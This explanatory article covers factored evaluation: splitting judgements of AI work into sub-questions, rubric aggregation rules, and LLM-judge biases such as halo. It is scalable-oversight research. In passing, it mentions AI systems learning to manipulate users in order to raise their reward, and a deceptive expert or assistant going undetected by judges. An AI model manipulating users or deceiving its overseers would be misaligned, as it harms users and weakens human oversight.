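# Factored evaluation: judging AI work through separate sub-questions

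## What is factored evaluation, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Factored evaluation is a way of judging a complex piece of work by splitting the judgement into smaller questions. Different people, or separate runs of an AI model, answer the questions, and a rule or a further judge combines the answers into one verdict. The more familiar alternative is holistic judgement, in which a judge looks over the whole work and gives an overall verdict. AI safety researchers developed factored evaluation in the late 2010s because they expected AI systems to produce work that no single judge could check in full.

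Suppose a man of 58 asks an AI system about his left calf, which has been swollen and sore since he came off a long flight three days ago. The system replies that he has strained a muscle. It cites a clinical guideline, advises rest, ice and gentle stretching, and sets this out in four short paragraphs. A doctor could read the reply and give it a mark out of ten. Alternatively, four judges could each take one criterion, meaning one quality on which to judge the work:

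- the diagnosis is right;
- the cited evidence is accurate (the guideline exists and contains what the reply attributes to it);
- the advice follows from the diagnosis;
- the text is clear.

An aggregation rule, such as adding up points, then turns the four answers into a verdict. Any of the judges could be a language model, which researchers call an LLM judge.

A doctor can read four paragraphs in a minute, so nobody needs to split this judgement. Splitting is meant for work that is much longer, or much further beyond the judge's knowledge.

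### Work that nobody can check whole

Developers need judgements of AI work to decide whether to rely on it and to train the systems that produce it. In training, the model learns to increase the judge's scores, so mistakes that the judge overlooks go uncorrected and may even earn a reward.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But when the task is setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, no single person can take in enough of the situation to tell good performance from bad. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale". Developers could wait for results, but for a city's transit system, each new data point would take about ten years. So they often reward something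 they can measure now, such as user satisfaction, and a system that pursues it hard enough may learn to manipulate the users.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that a human judge cannot reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues think human judges will run short of time before they run short of expertise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code, and the paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

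In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about the limits of human expertise. They focus on tasks that have no clear marking scheme and that people misjudge in systematic ways, such as deciding from a large set of experiments whether the next model is safe to deploy. If developers train a model on human approval of such work, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people do not spot. One remedy the paper considers is to split the task into parts that are easier to judge. Some parts will still call for judgement on which experts disagree, but the paper argues that splitting helps as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. It leaves open how far that holds for AI safety research.

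### From amplification to factored cognition

The idea began as a way for a person and a weak question-answering system to answer questions that the system could not answer alone. In an example from Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016), a person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but the system cannot answer this directly. The person instead asks it how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

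Christiano also described a case where this might fail. A large group has to write a good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and none has ever learned calculus. No single member will understand the theory in that time, so the understanding would have to be held by the group as a whole, which must still write individual sentences that are correct. He called this a hard problem and did not offer a solution.

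Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned the scheme into a training method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into sub-questions, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The developers then train the model to predict the answer this team would give. The improved model replaces the old copies, which makes the team a little better, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of people. In 2018 the researchers tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and the model learned them almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. However, a hand-coded algorithm supplied every decomposition instead of a person, and the researchers wrote that the results did not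 show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, set out to study this question. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the question with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back immediately. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Factored cognition is Ought's term for arrangements like this, which break thinking into "many small and mostly independent tasks", each done by someone who sees little of the context.

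By July, Ought (2018) had a taxonomy of ways to split up thinking and two prototype apps, but had run only informal tests with one user at a time. Near the end of the year, groups of seven to ten participants worked through reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, mostly in 90-second slices. According to Ought's December 2018 update, a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted in the one-hour sessions. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

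### Why Ought moved from producing to judging

In March 2019 Ought switched its participants from splitting up the work of answering a question to splitting up the work of judging answers that somebody else had given. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference with a request to find all the nouns in a sentence. Previously a participant had to return a list of nouns, but under factored evaluation the participant sees two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one.

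Some of the reasons were practical. If experts, human or machine, can already write good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their abilities out of fragments. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up the work of producing answers had also required extremely large trees of questions. Ought considered pruning these trees by letting fully informed participants answer the easy branches while an adversary chose which of the other branches to explore. It noticed that this was already close to evaluation.

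Ought's remaining reason concerned training, and it looks the most solid of the four. A demonstration gives a model one example of good behaviour, but if the model cannot copy it exactly, the example doesn't show which deviations are worse. A judgement that one answer is better than another does provide that information, so developers can use it directly as a reward. Christiano and colleagues had also suspected that many important applications would use a reward learned from the amplified team's output.

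The practical reasons have proved weaker. Christiano had already suggested in 2016 that evaluating experts' arguments is only superficially easier than solving problems from scratch, because a group that can evaluate arguments can quite easily build them too. The trees of sub-questions also grew large. In the worst case Ought reported, 22 participants spent more than two months on 195 assignments covering 42 sub-questions, and nobody answered the top-level question.

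Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from June 2019, explains factored evaluation through a decision about laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because of the risk of complications, and another recommends it because it pays for itself over ten years. The person asking cannot tell who is right. But if two other experts disagree about which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, the person can read the posts and reward the more accurate list. Questions such as "What factors should I consider?" fall between these two in difficulty and become answerable once the simpler ones are settled. Factored evaluation breaks hard questions into simpler ones until it reaches questions that a judge can check directly. For machine-learning readers, the talk adds that this is effectively amplification with reinforcement learning as its training step.

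Ought tested the scheme on reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. Two experts read a whole review, and each gave an answer about it. One expert was honest and the other was trying to deceive. A judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between their answers. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which another judge chose between two answers. Only the quotations from the review were guaranteed to be genuine. The scheme is closely related to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, and Ought (2020) then tested smaller, fixed trees of claims and quotations.

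Evaluators can also split an evaluation by aspect, as in the swollen calf example. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) imagined training a system to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistant systems would summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow the development of the characters and assess the flow of the prose, and a person would use their reports to judge the draft. They warned that the list of aspects has to be exhaustive, because a model may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. In the calf example, none of the four criteria covers whether the reply tells the man when to seek urgent help.

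How much work can usefully be split remains unsettled. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counts Wu and colleagues' 2021 work on summarising whole books as an early success on a realistic task. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a study in which handing out sub-tasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The sub-questions brought out what a conversation was about but did not capture whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which was the purpose of the task. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

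### Four meanings of "independent"

The word "independent" is common in this literature and refers to at least four different properties. For example, Ought wrote of "mostly independent tasks". In iterated amplification, an "independent copy" of the model answers each sub-question. Bowkis and colleagues write that combining evidence would be straightforward if each piece were independent.

Sub-questions can be independent in the sense of isolation, which means that judges answer them in separate contexts, each without seeing the other questions or their answers. Whoever runs the evaluation can achieve this by giving each judge one question. Isolation does not ensure the other properties, which depend on the questions, the judges, and what makes the work valuable.

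Two questions are logically independent if every combination of answers to them is possible. If the AI system had listed several possible causes of the swelling without settling on any, its reply would contain no diagnosis that could be right or from which the advice could follow. A judge who sees only the question about advice might take the first cause on the list for the diagnosis and answer yes, while the judge of the diagnosis reports that there is none. These answers contradict each other, but neither judge will notice because neither sees the other's answer.

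Isolating judges from each other stops one from copying another's mistake, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that both would make on their own. Suppose the man in fact has a blood clot in a deep vein, for which a swollen calf after a long flight is a well-known warning sign, and the reply misquotes its guideline as calling such swelling harmless. Two copies of one language model judge the diagnosis and the evidence from memory, in separate contexts, and each misses its error one time in ten. If their misses are uncorrelated, both miss on the same occasion one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If both misses come from the same gap in the model's medical knowledge, that figure rises to one in ten, and the second check adds no protection against the first one's failure.

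Bowkis and colleagues trace such shared mistakes to common weights, training data and training methods, and note that human reviewers share biases too. In their example, ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, but all ten rest on the same unproven assumption, so anyone who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence becomes far too confident. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem, because a group can be dependent even when no pair in it is correlated. They argue that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine correlated sub-judgements.

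Finally, the value of meeting one criterion can depend on whether the others are met. The original reply diagnosed a muscle strain when the man had a blood clot, but it quoted its guideline correctly, its advice of rest and ice does follow from a strain, and its text is clear. If each criterion is worth 25 points and the judges make no mistakes, the reply scores 75 out of 100, and the man stays at home with the clot. Sound advice for a strain is worth very little to someone who does not have one, and the clear writing and genuine citation may only make him more likely to follow it. The score is too high because the aggregation rule gives the advice its full 25 points whether or not the diagnosis is right.

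## How is a judgement split into questions and put back together?

The swollen-calf reply's score of 75 resulted from four choices: which questions to ask, what to show each judge, what kind of answer to collect, and how to combine the answers. Changing any one of them could have changed the score.

### Ways to divide the work

The calf example splits the judgement by criterion, so each judge reads the whole reply with one quality in mind. An evaluator could instead divide up the reply itself:

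- by factual claim, so that one judge checks whether the guideline exists and another whether it recommends rest for a strained calf;
- by step of the argument, so that one judge decides whether the symptoms point to a strain and another whether a strain calls for rest and ice;
- by part of the text, so that each of the four paragraphs goes to a different judge.

A long document is easy to split by part, but a judge who sees only the fourth paragraph can't notice that it contradicts the first. Splitting by step is useful when a model might reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), gives this reason for it.

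When a judgement is split by claim, the judge can list the claims in the AI system's answer and check each one against a reference answer, meaning an answer already known to be good. This exposes false statements. To find omissions, the judge can instead list the claims in the reference answer and look for each one in the AI system's answer. In the calf example, only the list made from the reference answer would contain "a doctor should examine the leg today". *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares the two methods.

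Some evaluators keep the questions whole and split the judging into steps, telling a single judge to read, then analyse, then score. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) distinguishes this from splitting a broad criterion such as fluency into grammar, engagingness and readability. Only splitting the criterion gives separate answers that a rule can combine.

### Who writes the questions

Experts write the questions for many specialist tests. In *FinFIRST*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had more than 50 finance professionals write tasks for a test of financial research, work out reference answers and break those answers into criteria. One task asks what percentage of US social media advertising revenue in 2025 went to Meta's business in the United States and Canada. Its rubric gives 10 points for finding Meta's official filings and 10 for finding the industry report. Extracting four quarterly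 figures for Meta earns 30 points, and extracting the market total earns 20. The last 30 points are for adding up the quarters, working out the percentage and reporting it as 72.45%. A second expert checked every task by solving it from scratch. Fewer than one in ten candidate tasks made it through the full process.

A language model can write the questions far more cheaply. Given only the task, it can write questions for any task, but they tend to be general, such as "Is the diagnosis right?", which the judge needs medical knowledge to answer. If the model is also given a doctor's reference answer, it can write questions like "Does the reply mention a possible blood clot?", which almost anyone can check. But a reference answer may be only one of several good ones, so Wang and colleagues' experts recorded acceptable alternatives and numerical tolerances.

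Questions can also come from the mistakes a judge model has made on practice examples, as *SESSE* (2026) describes. These questions are specific to that model's weaknesses, so a developer who changes the judge has to generate them again.

### What makes a question usable

A usable question covers one thing. "Is the diagnosis right and clearly explained?" has no good yes-or-no answer if the diagnosis is right but the explanation is muddled. A method called RRD, which *Prosa* (2026) summarises, therefore has a model split the coarse criteria in a draft rubric and remove criteria that overlap or conflict.

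The judge must also be able to check each item. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, requires every item to be a complete sentence that makes sense alone. "Discuss with oncologist" becomes "The response should recommend that the user discuss this case with an oncologist." This matters more when the judge sees each item in isolation, because it can't use neighbouring items to guess the meaning. Wang and colleagues' reviewers also checked fairness, and rejected criteria that required a source or format not specified in the task.

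Repetition is harder to spot, since each question may look fine by itself. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two answers about longer opening or working hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but scores higher, because its recommendation earns credit under three overlapping criteria.

Finally, the questions should together cover everything important, which makes it harder to keep the list short. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried lists of different lengths for a Chinese medical test. Short lists missed the core of a case, while long ones spread the evaluation across minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so they settled on 30. But when physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, other physicians found that the answers met only 10.19 of the 30 criteria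 on average. The physicians may have written too briefly, but it seems at least as likely that a list long enough to cover everything important also includes much that a competent doctor would leave out.

### What each judge sees, and what it returns

In the Chinese medical test, the judge receives the clinical case, the AI system's answer and a single criterion. Wang and colleagues instead give one judge the full list of criteria and tell it to decide each one "independently", but the judge can still see the others while answering. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that both arrangements are in use.

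Hiding the other questions from a judge is a separate choice from hiding parts of the work. The judge deciding whether the calf advice follows from the diagnosis needs to see the diagnosis, but not the question about clarity.

Judges can answer each question with a mark on a scale or with yes or no. Chen and colleagues describe yes/no criteria as testing "whether" rather than "how much". Some evaluators also allow "cannot assess". Others collect several answers to the same question. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems respond to people in crisis, three judges answer and the majority decides. Evaluators also need a rule for when a judge fails to give a usable answer. Zheng and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as "not met", so a fault in the judge can lower the score of the work.

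### BinEval from start to finish

BinEval, which Sangwoo Cho and colleagues introduced in *Ask, Don't Judge*, uses language models for every step before the final arithmetic. It starts with the task prompt, which describes the job, such as summarising a news article. A model follows a fixed set of instructions to list what the task requires and turn each requirement into yes/no questions. It groups the questions under dimensions such as coherence and fluency. A judge model then answers each question independently for each piece of work.

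The score on a dimension is the share of its questions that received a yes, and the overall score is the share of all questions that did. Suppose three of four consistency questions and all six fluency questions received a yes. The dimension scores are 0.75 and 1, and the overall score is 0.9. Averaging the two dimension scores would give 0.875. The overall score is higher because fluency has more questions and so counts for more, even though nobody chose that weighting.

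The main test was SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had rated for fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a blog summary of the paper, gives BinEval's average rank correlation with the human ratings as 0.563, the highest of the methods compared. A correlation of 1 would mean that BinEval and the people ranked the summaries in the same order. BinEval led on every dimension except relevance, where it lost to G-Eval, which has a model reason and then give a single score per dimension. BinEval also had the best average on a set of dialogues and narrowly beat G-Eval on a test of factual consistency.

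BinEval's 0.563 came from a Claude model and G-Eval's best results from GPT-4, so the difference may reflect the model as well as the method. NotesByLex adds that BinEval also beat G-Eval when BinEval ran on gpt-oss, a weaker model, which makes the choice of model a less likely explanation. The blog attributes BinEval's weakness on relevance to the breadth of that criterion, which makes it hard to divide into separate checks.

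BinEval keeps every answer, so its developers could see which questions led to disagreement with human ratings and have a model rewrite the judge's prompt. In one experiment, this raised the result for fluency by 0.119 but did not improve the result for relevance.

### Rules for combining the answers

Let $z_k$ be the answer to question $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let there be $K$ questions. The commonest rule is a weighted sum:

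$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

The weight $w_k$ is the importance of question $k$. BinEval's overall score is the special case in which every weight is $1/K$.

An all-must-pass rule sets a pass mark $t$, and one failure sinks the work:

$$S=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_k \ge t \text{ for every } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the minimum rule, the work gets its worst mark:

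$$S=\min_k z_k$$

If all the answers are yes or no, these last two rules are identical.

The weights in a weighted sum can also come from people's overall verdicts. If $h_n$ is the overall rating that people gave to work $n$, and $z_{nk}$ is that work's mark on question $k$, the evaluator can choose the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

$$\sum_n \Big(h_n-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_{nk}\Big)^2$$

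Suppose a second AI system answers the man with the swollen calf. It correctly tells him that he may have a clot and should see a doctor today, but it gets some details of its guideline wrong and uses jargon that obscures the warning. The judges give the first reply 0, 1, 1 and 1 on diagnosis, evidence, advice and clarity, and the second reply 1, 0.6, 1 and 0.3. Suppose also that doctors' ratings of many earlier replies yield weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four questions.

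| Rule | First reply (strain) | Second reply (clot) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.725 | First |
| All must reach 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.3 | Second |
| Weights fitted to doctors' ratings | 0.40 | 0.89 | Second |

The judges' marks are the same in every row, yet the ranking changes. Under all-must-pass, the second reply fails for its jargon just as completely as the first fails for missing the clot. The second reply would have passed with a pass mark of 0.3.

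Real systems can also change rank depending on how their scores are combined. On Wang and colleagues' financial tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash earned 76.75% of the weighted points and DeepSeek V4 Flash earned 71.37%, but DeepSeek met every criterion on 60 of the 123 tasks, compared with 55 for Gemini. Missing evidence explains much of this reversal. Of Gemini's 78 correct answers, 27 lacked some of the required support, compared with 12 of DeepSeek's 70.

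The top model in the same table also changes with the scoring rule, but that reversal is less convincing. Claude Opus 5 led on points, 87.61% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.92%, while Sol met every criterion on more tasks. However, Wang and colleagues scored six missing Sol outputs as failures. Over the tasks with valid outputs, Sol would have averaged about 90.3% and Opus 88.3%, so Sol would have led under both rules.

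All-must-pass also works poorly for long lists, since physicians met an average of about 10 criteria out of 30. Zheng and colleagues compromise by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria, then equal credit for each further criterion up to 30. They based the threshold on the physicians' average, but the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score zero.

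### HealthBench's points

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations, uses a weighted sum that also has penalties. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for another implementation of the test, describes 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, which came out of work with 262 physicians. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the judge's answer $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the response to conversation $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. With $w_{ij}$ for the points, the score for the conversation is:

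$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij},0)}$$

The denominator includes only the positive points, so a perfect response scores 1. For a negative criterion, a "yes" means the response did the bad thing and loses points.

A HealthBench-style rubric for the calf might give 10 points for the diagnosis, 4 for the evidence, 5 for the advice and 2 for clarity. The first reply would earn 11 of 21 points, or 0.52. A fifth criterion could deduct 10 points for recommending home treatment without saying when to seek urgent help, a danger the other four criteria don't cover. The first reply's score would then fall to 1/21, or 0.05.

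The benchmark score is the average of the conversation scores, but accounts differ on how negative scores are handled. Inspect Evals allows negative scores for single conversations and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each response's score before averaging. For two responses that score −0.5 and 0.7, the first method gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.35, so the second is more lenient towards a model that is occasionally dangerous.

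### Where the weights come from

Experts set the points in HealthBench. Yang and colleagues show why equal weights can fail when no expert has set any. A reply that names the wrong capital of France can beat a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They ask a model which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting each pair in both orders, and compute the weights that best fit the answers. They report that these weights beat equal weights on six sets of human or reference preferences.

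*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent gains from a different weighting method or a tree-shaped rubric when the criteria and verdicts stayed the same. This appears to conflict with the earlier result, but the baseline already used importance scores from 1 to 5. The two results are compatible if rough weights give most of the benefit and refining them adds little.

A weighted sum may also be the wrong kind of rule, because the value of one criterion can depend on another. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fitted rules to reviewers' overall ratings, allowing any rule in which a better mark never lowers the rating. Of all the settings the researchers tried, the one that forced the rule to be a weighted sum predicted unseen ratings worst.

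### What separate calls cost

If each question goes to a model in its own call, the number of calls is the number of questions times the number of works. One pass through HealthBench takes more than 48,000 calls, typically 10 to 20 per conversation. Asking each question more than once multiplies the total again. *DistressBench* runs each model three times and collects three verdicts on every criterion in each run, for a total of nine per criterion. *SESSE* needs about 282 calls per example at one of its settings.

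Asking each question in a separate call raises the cost by less than it raises the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch had three LLM judges answer 5,003 questions about 1,021 texts, once with a call per question and once with a call per text. Using a call per question took 4.9 times as many calls, but cost 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the money went on the text that the judges generated, including their reasoning, and judges have to generate some for every question either way. Some providers also charged less for the instructions that opened every call.

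Asking each question in a separate call costs more than asking them all in one call, and the gap widens as the work gets longer. Let $T$ be the cost of reading the work, $q$ the cost of reading and answering one question, and $K$ the number of questions. Separate calls cost roughly $K(T+q)$, and a joint call costs roughly $T+Kq$. With ten questions, separate calls cost 1.8 times as much as a joint call if $T$ equals $q$, and 9.2 times as much if $T$ is a hundred times $q$. Rao and Callison-Burch's texts were mostly short, such as chat replies and student essays. Factored evaluation is meant for much longer work, where the cost of separate calls would grow almost in proportion to the number of questions unless each judge reads only part of the work or the provider discounts repeated reading.

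When a separate call for each question is too expensive, evaluators can put several questions in one call, though the questions are then no longer judged in isolation. *BADGER* (2026), a system for evaluating AI tools in business, produces six scores in one call. On 50 test cases, these scores differed from separately produced ones by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the evaluation took about 65% less time.

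## Does a judge confuse criteria less when asked about each one separately?

BADGER's six scores hardly changed when a single call produced all of them, but separate calls might still help a judge keep the criteria apart. A judge who has just failed the calf reply on its diagnosis may let that impression carry over to the clarity score. Asking about clarity in a separate call leaves the judge no earlier mark to follow. In the most direct test of this idea, separate calls removed about half of the carry-over, but the test was small, and an older experiment found that judges mixed up criteria even when they answered one question at a time.

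### Conflation and halo

A judge conflates two criteria when it judges one by the other. For example, the first reply to the man with the swollen calf is clearly written, but its diagnosis is wrong. A judge conflates clarity and correctness if it marks the reply down for clarity because the diagnosis is wrong, or trusts the diagnosis because the writing is clear.

When a judge conflates criteria, its scores on them show halo, which is correlation beyond what the work itself explains. Halo can come from a bad impression of the work as well as a good one.

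Psychologists described halo in human raters long before language models were used as judges. Rao and Callison-Burch cite work by Thorndike (1920) and Cooper (1981), and give halo as one reason their main method asks one question per call. A more recent example comes from SummEval, the collection of news summaries used in BinEval's main test. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each of its 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe how the crowd workers' scores on the four criteria rose and fell together, while the experts' scores separated the criteria more clearly. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 out of 5 on every criterion. Their ratings hardly agreed with the experts' on coherence or relevance, and agreed less than chance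 would produce on consistency and fluency.

### Telling halo from good work

Correlated scores are weak evidence by themselves that a judge is confusing criteria, because work that is good in one way is often good in others. A student who argues well has usually read a lot and so tends to spell well too. Even a perfectly fair judge would give that student high marks for both, so the two scores would correlate across a class.

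A sounder test is to deliberately damage only one quality. If someone adds spelling mistakes to a summary, its mark for grammar should fall but its mark for factual accuracy should not. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the general principle in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a verdict should change when an edit alters the quality being judged and stay the same when it doesn't. The test depends on edits that affect no other quality, and a spelling mistake that turns "now" into "not" also changes the facts.

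The other approach is to work out what mark each essay should get and look at what is left over. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with a model from educational testing. Let $P_k$ be the probability that essay $n$ gets mark $k$ from judge $j$ on criterion $d$, in repetition $r$. The model is:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_d-\rho_r-\tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the essay, $\alpha_j$ the severity of the judge, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of the criterion, $\rho_r$ the effect of the repetition and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching that mark from the one below. Together they give an expected mark. The residual is the actual mark minus the expected one, put on a common scale.

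Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for both grammar and argument, but the judge gives 160 for each. The difference between the actual and predicted score, called the residual, is 40 on both criteria. One such case means little, but if the two residuals go in the same direction for essay after essay, something other than the essays' general quality links them. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between residuals over all pairs of criteria.

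On Brazilian school essays, the raw correlations among a judge's marks averaged between .48 and .79, depending on the judge, while the residual correlations averaged only .15 to .49. The residual measure can still overstate halo, because the model gives each essay only one number for quality. If two criteria are more closely related than the others, as grammar and vocabulary might be, some of that real link will count as halo.

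### What the 2024 experiments found

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the damage test on a large scale. They took 1,000 short texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and damaged each in 18 ways. Some edits added spelling mistakes or awkward inversions, while others deleted a sentence or contradicted the source. GPT-4 wrote most of the damaged versions from hand-made examples. Forty people then judged a sample of the edits, deciding on which criteria each one should lower the score. When they used the most detailed definitions of the criteria, they agreed with the researchers in 94.4% of cases.

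GPT-3.5 scored every version from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. The undamaged texts scored close to 5, so the largest possible fall was about 4 points. The average falls for three kinds of damage were:

| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
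| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Spelling mistakes lowered grammaticality and fluency scores the most, as they should, but they also took more than a point off coherence and non-contradiction. Conflicting facts lowered scores more. In one example, the edit changed a friend's advice in the summary from saying that other tablets are better than Apple's to recommending Apple. The new sentence is grammatical, yet edits of this kind lowered grammaticality scores by 2.78 points. Putting the sentences in the wrong order should have lowered coherence scores, but it barely changed any score.

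GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the marks that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically to evaluate text, was the worst of the three at both.

Hu and colleagues asked about one criterion at a time, and these judges still confused criteria. Their design can't show whether asking about several criteria together would have been worse. Telling the judge to rely only on the stated criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. It also did not reliably help to have the judge list specific faults before scoring, check its own evaluation afterwards, or read the definitions of the other criteria. When the researchers left the criterion blank, the judge still reacted strongly to bad grammar and contradictions. They concluded that the models react this way by default when they evaluate text.

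When a language model scores several criteria in one answer, its earlier scores can also influence the later ones, because each part of the answer depends on what the model has already written. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score SummEval's summaries on all four criteria in one output. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at .979, while human scores for the same criteria correlated at only .315.

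Good summaries being good in both ways can't explain a gap that wide, since the people rated the same summaries. But the gap doesn't show that the first score caused the second, because one general impression could have produced both. Stureborg and colleagues therefore moved coherence to different places in the list, this time with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' was .400 when coherence came first, .391 second, .359 third and .368 fourth. Earlier scores seem to pull later ones slightly away from the experts' view.

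Newer models still follow earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues showed judges a text together with scores from previous rounds of revision. New scores shifted towards the old ones in seven of eight models, and neither a warning to ignore the old scores nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect. This is only indirect evidence about a list of criteria, because the earlier scores were for previous revisions, not other criteria. It does suggest that hiding a score works better than telling the judge to ignore it.

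A judge can also conflate criteria when it combines its own scores. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They asked the judge to rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style and to give an overall preference, without telling it how to weight the five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was .999 for style, .963 for completeness, .881 for correctness, .727 for safety and .114 for conciseness.

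The researchers read this as judges silently reweighting the criteria in favour of style. The correlations are equally compatible with the reverse, in which a judge likes an answer overall and so gives it a good mark for style. The researchers got better evidence by damaging one model's answers. Rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%, shortening them as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and changing one important fact in each lowered it by 13%. The comparison is not quite even, because the sarcasm affects every sentence while a false fact may affect only one. Still, a reader who acts on the answer would probably mind the false fact more.

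### Five criteria and one impression

A follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, used the same benchmark with four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Each judge gave all five ratings and the overall verdict in a single output. Its instructions were not to mix criteria, and they included the example that completeness has no bearing on correctness. Correlations between the criteria were still above 0.93 for most pairs. These are raw correlations, so some of the agreement may come from answers that really were good or bad on several criteria at once. However, conciseness and completeness should conflict at least some of the time, and correlations this high suggest that the ratings rarely reflected this.

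The researchers also asked how much of the overall verdict the five ratings could explain. If $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$ and $f_{i1},\dots,f_{i5}$ are the ratings on the criteria, they fitted:

$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij}+\epsilon_i$$

The weights $\beta_j$ are those that best predict the judge's own verdicts, and $\epsilon_i$ is the part that the ratings don't explain. They then tried a more flexible version with squares and products of the ratings, which explained only two to four percentage points more. Even with the flexible version, much of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained:

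| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
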